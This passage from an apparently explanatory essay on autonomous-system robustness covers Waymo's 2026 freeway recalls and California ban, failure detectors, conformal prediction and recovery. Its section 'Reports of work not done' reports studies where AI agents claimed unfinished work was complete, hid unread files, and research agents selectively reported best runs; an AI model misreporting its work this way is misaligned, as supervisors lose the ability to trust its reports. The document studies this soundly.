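Doyle also warned about demonstrations in a 2010 paper with David Alderson, and Woods later named the warning Doyle's catch. Modern simulation and prototyping tools let engineers show almost anything working if they make the conditions ideal enough. Real conditions are less favourable, so the system needs extra robustness to cope with them, and a successful demonstration is little evidence that it has any.

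A demonstration can even favour the worse machine. On dry ground, the brittle robot from the snow example has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at 20 jobs in a row, while the steady robot has only a 54 percent chance. An investor who watched both would probably buy the brittle robot, even though it fails in snow.

Doyle's catch applies only if the demonstration leaves out conditions that matter, and companies can reply that they test on real streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo expands in stages, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. By the company's figures, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record is much stronger evidence than a demonstration, so the catch has little force for conditions in which the cars have already driven, but it still applies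 when conditions change.

### Closed lanes

Waymo's year on American freeways shows how hard it is to close a gap in preparation even after finding it. The company described the first half of the story in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the second half, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the federal filing for the November recall, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds dates and the number of vehicles.

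| 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, a recall of 3,871 vehicles, and new software in all of them by 29 June |
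| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed lanes | A software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes marked off with cones | A recall of 4,488 vehicles, filed on 19 November |

The company made three changes, and after each one cars drove into closed lanes again. Roadworks are a foreseeable disturbance, but the software failed on details of how they were laid out, with a sign on a ramp in April and a gap between cones in May. The problem is similar to McCarthy's rowing boat, because "stay out of roadworks" is a simple rule, but it is hard to state how a car can tell where roadworks begin.

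The May events may also illustrate Carlson and Doyle's point. Waymo said its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the first explanation is at least partly right, a behaviour that protected the cars from one danger led them into another.

The June remedy changed those priorities, improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. In case a car entered a construction zone anyway, Waymo also changed its operations to allow more remote assistance from people.

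California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports the two incidents that the department singled out. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break.

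Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car zigzags across the lanes with its lights on to hold back everything behind it, often so that crews can clear debris ahead. No sign announces it, and Hogan found his first one confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A Waymo in a traffic break instead drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake.

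California's restriction took effect on 11 November and bars Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It said the latest incidents came after the corrective actions taken after May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but Potter reports that it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

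The company says none of the closed-lane events in the November recall led to a collision or an injury. Eleven events in six weeks is also a small number for a fleet of more than 4,000 vehicles, although we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many freeway trips the cars made. The record is good evidence that disturbances outside the envelope keep occurring, as premise 2 requires, but not that they are common.

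### Hand signals and school buses

The second recall of 19 November concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. It came after a collision that Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes briefly. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. The company had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

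"Obey the officer" is another rule with no obvious end to its conditions. The car needs to know what to do when it loses sight of the officer. Hogan adds that someone who is not a police officer might wave cars through a red light, or a diversion might lead onto a freeway where the car is not allowed to drive. He expects companies to encounter such cases one at a time and fix them recall by recall. That may well work for each case, but the first car to encounter a new one will be unprepared for it.

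A system can fail to handle a disturbance its developers have prepared for, even one that happens every school day. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The company updated the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and according to Claims Journal most of the violations came after the company said the update was in place.

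### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, San Francisco set off fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic around the Presidio, the large park at the bridge's southern end. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". The bridge was closed, and many people nearby also reported losing mobile phone service. More than 30 cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

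Most of these conditions were foreseeable individually. The holiday's date is fixed, and the local website Underscore SF noted that the city had announced many of the road closures weeks in advance. Waymo said it had already served World Cup matches, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star Weekend in the city. Crowds, closures, slow traffic and low batteries were all familiar, but this time they occurred together.

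Lists of disturbances stay incomplete in large part because disturbances can combine. Twenty known disturbances make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody tests them all. Many combinations are harmless, but the harmful ones tend to be worse than the separate effects would suggest, as Fei and colleagues found with simulated robot arms.

The flat batteries also show that stopping safely is only a limited answer to Ashby. A stationary electric car still uses power for its computers and sensors, so waiting is safe only while the charge lasts. After that, the car has reached a dead end by Zilberstein's definition, at least for the trip it was making. A remote operator's advice cannot move it, so somebody has to send a truck.

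In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He was also thinking of the December 2025 blackout, when more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to the county transport authority (SFCTA). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his demand that companies "prove it before you deploy it". Doyle's catch makes that harder than it sounds. The earlier big events were real tests, which the cars passed by Waymo's account, but they did not reproduce the conditions of the July 4th evening.

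### What broad training changes

All four arguments are older than today's large models, and a sceptic could say that they describe machines nobody builds any more. Instead of writing a rule for each case, engineers can now train a model on an enormous range of text, images or driving, and it will often respond sensibly to situations that were not in the data. This is the most serious objection to premises 1 and 2, and it affects each of the four arguments differently.

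McCarthy's original qualification problem concerned programs that reason from written facts. It applies less directly to a learned model, which has no written list of conditions to complete. A current chatbot can name dozens of conditions that could stop a rowing boat from crossing a river, including some its makers never considered. The success of an action still depends on those conditions, however, and the model has to connect the right one with the scene in time to act. Trained networks are also harder to check, because engineers can read a list of rules and look for gaps, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a network.

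Ashby's inequality is a theorem, so it holds however a system is trained, but training can change the quantities in it. A model that treats a branch, a mattress and a toppled scooter as the same problem needs fewer responses, and one that can put together new manoeuvres has more responses available. Training does not remove physical limits, so more driving data will not let a taxi lift a barrier or charge its own battery in a traffic jam.

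If we apply Carlson and Doyle's argument to trained systems, the training data serve as the forecast. Broad data make a broad forecast, and a larger model may be able to improve in one condition without getting worse in another. The experimental evidence is mixed. More capable office agents tended to lose less performance to disturbances in Xu and colleagues' tests, but Fei and colleagues found that varied training data helped a robot arm cope with a moved camera far more than with a changed starting position.

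Doyle's catch, if anything, applies more strongly to general models, which can perform well in almost any demonstration. A good demonstration therefore separates strong systems from weak ones less well than it used to. The remedy is to examine field records instead, especially those from just after a change.

The Good-Turing estimate gives the share of disturbances that will be of a new kind, but a company also needs to know how many of those the machine will fail to handle. If 4 percent of disturbances are new and the model copes with nine in ten of those, only 0.4 percent are both new and too hard for it, or four a day in a fleet that meets 1,000 disturbances a day. Better generalisation to new disturbances would help to explain why some operators report falling rates of help requests.

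Growth has the opposite effect, because a fleet ten times the size would be back to 40 a day at the same rates. Expansion also breaks the assumption that the world stays the same. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) made this connection in August, when the company's cars were spreading to 15 American cities and still meeting situations they had "no script to handle". Premise 1 still holds after broad training, which widens the range of conditions a machine can handle but leaves that range limited. Premise 2 also holds for machines in open environments, but how many people it justifies keeping available depends on a rate that each operator has to measure, and measure again after every expansion.

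## Why a system may not notice that it is in trouble

Premise 3 is that a system outside its operating envelope often cannot notice that it is outside, or cannot reason its way back. It has to notice the problem before it can reason about it, and the delivery robot stuck on the thin branch never noticed. Every command it sent to the motors would have been correct on a clear pavement.

### Literal-minded machines

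A literal-minded machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. The model can be a map, a sensor reading or the internal state of a neural network. Norbert Wiener warned about such machines in 1950, and David Woods developed the warning into an account of them, first with Erik Hollnagel and later with Sidney Dekker. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applies the idea to AI agents. He expects more capable agents to cause larger accidents because people give them more authority.

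Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responded as designed to false sensor readings. Boeing had added the software, called MCAS, to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, its readings indicated that the nose was far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on an aircraft that had been flying normally. A second sensor gave a different reading, but MCAS did not compare the two. An alert meant to show pilots the disagreement did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet.

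A system can discover that its model is wrong only by comparing it with information from another source. The delivery robot could compare its wheel count with its camera picture. If the wheel count shows ten metres of travel but the view has not changed, one of them must be wrong. But a designer has to think of that comparison in advance, and the two sources have to fail independently, unlike the three sensors on the robot that went through the Chicago bus shelter.

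### Missed, false and misleading alarms

A warning system can stay silent during trouble, sound when nothing is wrong, or sound for the wrong reason. Woods reports that Rayo and colleagues found all three when they re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Missed warnings delayed or misled crews trying to work out what was happening. False alerts prompted crews to do things the situation did not call for. In other cases, the cues were too ambiguous to show which automated system was misbehaving, or a flood of alerts hid the important one.

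An alarm that gives the wrong diagnosis can be hard to deal with. Suppose mud on a delivery robot's lens makes its software report a blocked path. The supervisor draws a new path, the robot reports that this one is blocked too, and she may try several more before she suspects the lens.

Designers can reduce missed alarms by making a detector more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms, especially when real trouble is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 robot trips go wrong, and a detector catches nine of them but also sounds on 5 percent of the normal trips. The supervisor receives about 59 alarms, of which 50 are false. A less sensitive setting might sound on only 1 percent of normal trips and catch six of the ten failures. She would then receive about 16 alarms, but four robots would be in trouble without her knowing. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed failure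 does compared with an unnecessary interruption.

### Uncertain is not the same as unfamiliar

To raise an alarm, a system needs a number that rises when things go wrong. Engineers often use the model's uncertainty about its output, or the distance between the current input and the training data, measured in the features the network has learned. Both are used for out-of-distribution detection, the attempt to recognise inputs that differ in kind from the training data.

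Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a model's uncertainty nor an input's distance from the training data measures unfamiliarity. Software that sorts obstacles into pedestrians and bins is uncertain about a person crouching behind a bin, although it has seen thousands of people and bins. A mirrored shop door might produce a confident "clear path", because the reflection looks like pavement. A bin in an odd colour may be far from the training data but harmless, while a distance measure may miss a dangerous new object because the features that separate bins from people may leave out whatever makes it dangerous.

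Li and colleagues found that using larger models, adding more data, or combining the two kinds of measurement did not remove these errors. Generative models, which can estimate how probable an input is, also had fundamental limitations. This is a stronger result than a list of failed detectors because it explains why improving the same measurements may not help.

An operator may not need to detect unfamiliarity, because a robot can meet something new, such as a goat in its path, without failing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector called FIPER that tries to predict failure directly. It raises an alarm only when separate checks on the robot's observations and on its planned actions both give a warning. Requiring both should reduce false alarms about harmless novelties, but FIPER will miss a failure that triggers only one check.

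### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a more exact statistical method for deciding when to ask for help. It turns a model's confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots whose next steps came from a language model. In their system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

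With 99 past cases and a target error rate of 10 percent, the method works like this:

1. A person marks the correct next step in each of the 99 cases. The score for a case is 1 minus the model's confidence in that correct step, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
2. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉ as its threshold. Here *N* is the number of cases, *ε* is the target error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
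3. In a new situation, the software keeps every option whose score is no higher than 0.70, which means every option with a confidence of at least 0.30.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

A delivery robot might produce these confidences in front of a dog and in front of the large branch:

| Next step | Dog | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.88 | 0.08 |
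| Drive over the twigs | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Go round by the gutter | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Anything else | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Options kept | 1 | 2 |
| Result | The robot waits | The robot asks which |

This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. The score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being in the first 90 places. When it is, the correct step is among the options kept, and a person who answers correctly will pick it.

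The 10 percent error rate is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the company might have collected. For any one set, the true rate could easily be 7 or 13 percent. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, chosen so that the target would hold with 99 percent probability.

The argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model gives the right answer low confidence in many past cases, which lowers the confidence an option needs to be kept. More options then remain, and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched from Google's PaLM 2 to GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards the last options on the list, the system still met its target of 85 percent, but it asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

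They also tested a real robot in an office kitchen, again with a target of 85 percent. It settled on a correct plan in 87 percent of trials, compared with 62 percent when it could not ask. But it completed the task in only 76 percent, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not its physical execution, so the arm could still drop an apple. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes everything relevant in the scene. In the thin branch example, that text would read "clear pavement", one option would remain, and the robot would drive on without asking.

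### When new cases stop resembling the old

The argument about 100 equally likely places fails if the new case comes from a different source. It requires what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the scores stays the same however they are reordered (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). An unexpected disturbance breaks this condition almost by definition.

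Suppose the company collected its 99 cases in summer, and 5 percent of situations in the first winter involve ice. The error rate is still 10 percent on clear ground, but on ice, where the robot most needs to ask for help, it is 80 percent because the model gives high confidence to driving on. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 80, or 13.5 percent, which might look like a small miss because so few situations involve ice.

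The company can also break the guarantee by updating the system. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that updating a system's safety margins changes how it behaves, which can change the situations it gets into and so the scores it produces. A software update meant to make a robot safer may therefore require new calibration cases.

Several newer methods relax the requirement, and each needs some other assumption in its place. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe three of them for vehicles that must predict how people around them will move:

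- Robust conformal prediction adds a margin to the threshold, large enough to cover any change up to a chosen size. The designer has to choose that size in advance, and a surprise may exceed it.
- Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as results come in. It controls the error rate averaged over time, but does not ensure safety at any particular moment. It also has to find out when it was wrong, which the robot on the thin branch never does.
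- Rahaman and colleagues' own method watches a measurable condition, such as traffic density, and uses a generative model to produce artificial calibration cases for the current value. They add a robust margin because the artificial cases are imperfect.

In simulation, the recalibration method led to fewer safety violations than one that kept its original calibration. A robot could use it to adjust to changes that its designers had thought to measure, such as crowds or heavy rain, but not to other changes.

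In a task that involved sorting toy food, KnowNo's robot asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the language model to account for the conformal procedure leads to smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than earlier methods.

### Detectors that have seen only success

Many robot failure detectors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms rather than missed failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, recorded 19 successful runs of each task, noted the highest warning score in each run, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The rule from KnowNo sets the threshold at the 19th-lowest score (20 × 0.95 = 19), which is the largest of the 19. A new successful run then has at most a one-in-20 chance of setting off the alarm.

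That figure doesn't limit how many failing runs stay below the threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges that a guarantee about missed failures would need examples of failure, which its method is designed to work without. Such examples are slow and sometimes expensive to collect, and the failures a company has already recorded may not resemble the next one.

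Researchers now test whether detectors work beyond the tasks they were calibrated on. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on some tasks and tests it on others. Its alarm either stops the robot or brings in a person to take over. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its thresholds on three tasks and tests them on seven new ones, and *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training on deliberately altered scenes makes detectors more robust. These tests are harder and more useful than repeating the same task, although the researchers still choose what changes.

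There is some evidence that knowing when to ask for help can carry over to a new place. Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, trained a small network to decide at each step whether a simulated robot should continue or hand the controls to a person. The training rewarded progress and penalised steps taken by the person, with a larger penalty when the network was unsure whether to ask or the person had already taken a large share of the steps. The robot was then tested in a virtual copy of a university building that neither this network nor the robot's navigation network had seen. It reached its goal in less than 10 percent of trips by itself, and in 93 percent, apparently 13 trips out of 14, when a person took about 23 percent of the steps. The sample is tiny, and a robot that fails so often alone has many good moments to ask, but the asking network was still useful in a building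 where the navigation network rarely succeeded by itself.

### Confidence and success in software agents

A language-model agent can estimate its own chances in words. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how good such estimates are on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work.

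| Model | Actual success | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate afterwards | Sorting score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 |

The sorting score is the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models were far too confident after finishing, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Estimates made before work began sorted the tasks slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, perhaps because plausible code raises a model's estimate even when the code is wrong. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

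An agent's confidence usually fell partway through a task, by about the same amount whether the task went on to succeed or fail. The drop was therefore not good evidence that the agent had noticed trouble. A company that called a person whenever confidence dropped would interrupt good runs about as often as bad ones.

Overconfidence and poor sorting need different remedies. A company can use past results to correct a model's estimates if they are too high on average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this cut the average gap between estimated and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1. But the correction leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it does not help people decide which tasks to check. Asking the reviewing copy to hunt for bugs improved the order for the other two models, raising Claude's score for ordering from 0.55 to 0.64. In one task, the ordinary review gave a one-line fix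 that failed an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-hunting review found that a later step would discard the new field and gave the fix a 25 percent chance.

Stronger models can be better at judging their own chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal before starting. Every model was overconfident, but GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell, so the overestimates grew to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B.

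Asking an agent to track its uncertainty also slightly lowers its success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of doing so across five models and five sets of tasks. The average success rate was 28.6 percent with the simplest method and 27.0 percent with the most elaborate. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets, whichever method it used.

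### Reports of work not done

Supervisors of software agents often see only a final message, so a false report of success has the same effect as a missed alarm. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations handled by eight families of models. In 1,730 of them, the company's records did not end up as the task required. About 36 percent of those failures ended with a message that the job was done, such as a confirmation of a refund that the database did not contain. That is only 6 percent of all the conversations, but a supervisor who saw only the final messages could not tell which ones they were.

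The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model generates long chains of reasoning before it answers. Advani found that these often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on long but feasible tasks. Agents built on twelve models reviewed collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and reported how they had done it. The researchers compared each report with a log of the files the agent had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another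 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap.

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete reviews, with rates ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 77 percent, but their users knew that the files still needed checking.

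These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. However, their measure of reading favoured the agents, because it counted a file as read if an agent had read even one line of it.

Wiener's machine lacks the information that would reveal its mistake, but these agents had a record of every file they had opened, so better sensors would not help them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that looks finished, though they did not test this. OpenAI had blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later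 GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

An agent can more easily make a poor result look good when its task is research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new method for training AI models. The target was the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

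The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best scores. If chance moves each score by about one point, the best of ten identical runs will be 1.5 points too high on average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up at all. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length without making clear that the mechanisms did little or came from existing work.

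The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, the researchers had to check every result themselves. They also describe progress as exceptionally fast and say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

### Checks from outside

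False reports of success are much rarer when something other than the agent can test the result. In the telecom part of Advani's customer-service data, the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked, and only 3 percent of failures ended in a false claim of success. In the airline and retail parts, where only the agent could change the records, the figure was 45 to 48 percent. Advani does not call this proof, because telecom was the only part where the customer could check the result, and it may differ in other ways.

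In programming, automated tests often provide such a check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through a main set of 504 steps and a further set of tasks involving software packages, and confirmed only 13 false or exaggerated claims of completion. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 of their steps. Codex CLI made one of the 13 claims. It began its message by saying that both functions were in place but later reported that its own tests had failed, so a supervisor who read to the end would have found the problem.

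Agents in simulated physical environments also differ widely in whether they recognise the state of a task. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that language models controlling a simulated robot sometimes reported success after failing. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found the opposite mistake in the model InternVL3.5-38B, which reached its goal in 399 trials but in 201 of them never reported that it had finished, and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made that mistake only four times, so such models can avoid it.

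Advani had five other language models read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded, trying several sets of instructions. The best achieved a sorting score of only 0.64, largely because confident closing messages led to wrong judgments here too. A simple program that had learned which words and phrases tend to accompany false claims reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a person could review one conversation in ten, using the program to choose them would catch 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge.

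About half of the conversations the program picked out were false alarms, which is tolerable when a reviewer checks them but not when a system acts alone. When Advani trained such programs on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to around 0.8. A company can collect such examples once a new kind of failure has happened a few dozen times, but it has none when the failure first occurs.

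## Why recovery is harder than routine work

Premise 3 also covers systems that can detect a problem but cannot work out how to recover from it. Suppose the delivery robot on the thin branch compares its wheel count with its camera picture and detects that it is stuck. It still has to get off the branch, and the behaviours it used to drive along the pavement do not help it do that.

### The steps of recovery

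Recovery has roughly five steps, and each needs information that the robot can do without on a clear pavement.

1. Stop the damage. Spinning wheels heat the motors and drain the battery, so the robot should stop them. But stopping would be a bad choice halfway across a road, so the robot needs an estimate of the harm that each option would cause, including doing nothing.
2. Find the cause. Wheels also spin on ice, in mud, and when somebody picks the robot up. Each cause needs a different response.
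3. Restore a workable state. The robot might reverse off the branch, but it has to predict whether the wood will roll, snap or dig in. Its position estimate also needs correcting, because the software has counted metres that the robot never travelled.
4. Replan. The old route leads straight back onto the branch. A new one has to allow for the lost time and charge, and the best plan may be to give up on the delivery.
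5. Resume. The robot has to check that the repair worked and restart the job at the right point. This is easy when driving, but a software agent that restarts a payment at the wrong point may pay twice.

If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

Errors are often hard to diagnose because one symptom can have many causes. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) discusses robots that sort radioactive waste inside gloveboxes, sealed containers with poor visibility. A robot may grip a sharp object wrongly because the light is bad, something is blocking the camera, or a motor has drifted. A small correction fixes drift caused by electrical noise, but a failed motor needs repair or replacement. Nobody knows exactly what a waste canister contains until the robot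 empties it, so the task lacks a clear goal, which makes it hard to define what counts as an error.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An action is irreversible for a system if the system cannot afterwards return to a state from which it can finish the task. Whether the task can still be finished then depends on who is available to help. A delivery robot that rolls off a high kerb may be unable to climb back, but a passer-by can lift it. If the robot tips the meal into the gutter, nobody can restore the meal. Zilberstein's definition of a dead end allows for human help, so only the spilled meal counts as one.

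Trial and error works only while actions are reversible. The robot on the branch can try backing up, turning, and rocking back and forth, as long as no attempt prevents the next. After an irreversible action, such as when coding agents destroyed people's data, even a perfect diagnosis comes too late.

Late detection therefore delays recovery and can also make it impossible. Suppose a robot has misread its situation, and each further action has a 2 percent chance of doing something irreversible. If it notices after five actions, the chance that recovery is already impossible is about 10 percent. After 50 actions, it is 64 percent.

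A mistake that is harmless in one place can also be irreversible in another. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note that a bad grip on a sharp object would only scratch most robot arms. In a glovebox, it could tear the sleeve that protects the robot from contamination, or even let radioactive material out.

### Trouble on 445 dives

Most trouble in the field is not irreversible, at least when the machine has an experienced crew. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed reports from 445 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot whose missions usually last 12 to 24 hours. They classified each failure by its cause, the conditions in which it occurred and its effect on the mission. The cause could be hardware, software, the environment or a person. They distinguished three effects:

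- An abortive failure ends the mission, for example when navigation sensors fail and nobody can correct the robot's position from the surface.
- A deviative failure makes the robot do something other than planned, such as drifting off course after losing a thruster. Changing how the robot steers may fix it.
- A degradative failure has not yet visibly changed the robot's behaviour but may do so later. For example, a badly tuned controller may strain the hardware or waste charge.

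In the dive reports, 253 dives had no problems, 168 departed from the plan but achieved their main goals, and 24 ended early. So 88 percent of the dives with a failure still achieved their main goals. That figure includes minor departures from the plan, and Thierauf and Scheutz do not separate recoveries by the robot from those by its operators.

On dive 510, a methane sensor fixed to the outside of Sentry caused uneven drag, and the robot wandered off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. It still covered the planned depths. The operators limited its speed on later dives, a simple fix once somebody had connected the wandering with the sensor.

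### How small errors add up

Even a system that rarely makes mistakes needs to repair them if its tasks are long. Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability *e*, the system repairs a share *r* of its errors, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then:

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

The table shows the results for an error rate of 1 percent.

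| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 steps |
| Two in ten | 45% | 86 steps |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing every step falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. Repairing nine errors in ten lets the system complete tasks ten times as long, the same gain as making a tenth as many errors, but repairing only two in ten hardly helps.

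Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin make a similar calculation for a single task. If the first attempt fails 5 percent of the time, and recovery also fails 5 percent of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. They present this as a simplified example, and its main weakness is that whatever caused the first failure may still be present during recovery. Suppose ice causes four in five first failures and trying again on ice never works, while recovery from other failures still fails 5 percent of the time. The overall failure rate is then 4.05 percent, so recovery has lowered it by less than one percentage point.

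### Copying an expert who rarely makes mistakes

The formula also holds only if an error does not make further errors more likely, which is often not the case for robots that learn by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, people demonstrate a task many times and a model learns to predict what they would do in each situation. Skilled people make few mistakes, so their demonstrations include few of the situations that follow a mistake. The model's first mistake may therefore put the robot in an unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely.

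Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the resulting damage. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction *ε* of the situations that the expert encounters. Then:

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *T*²*ε*

The square appears because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 percent and the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It will then average about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If its errors were independent, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. The bound describes the worst case, but some problems show this quadratic growth.

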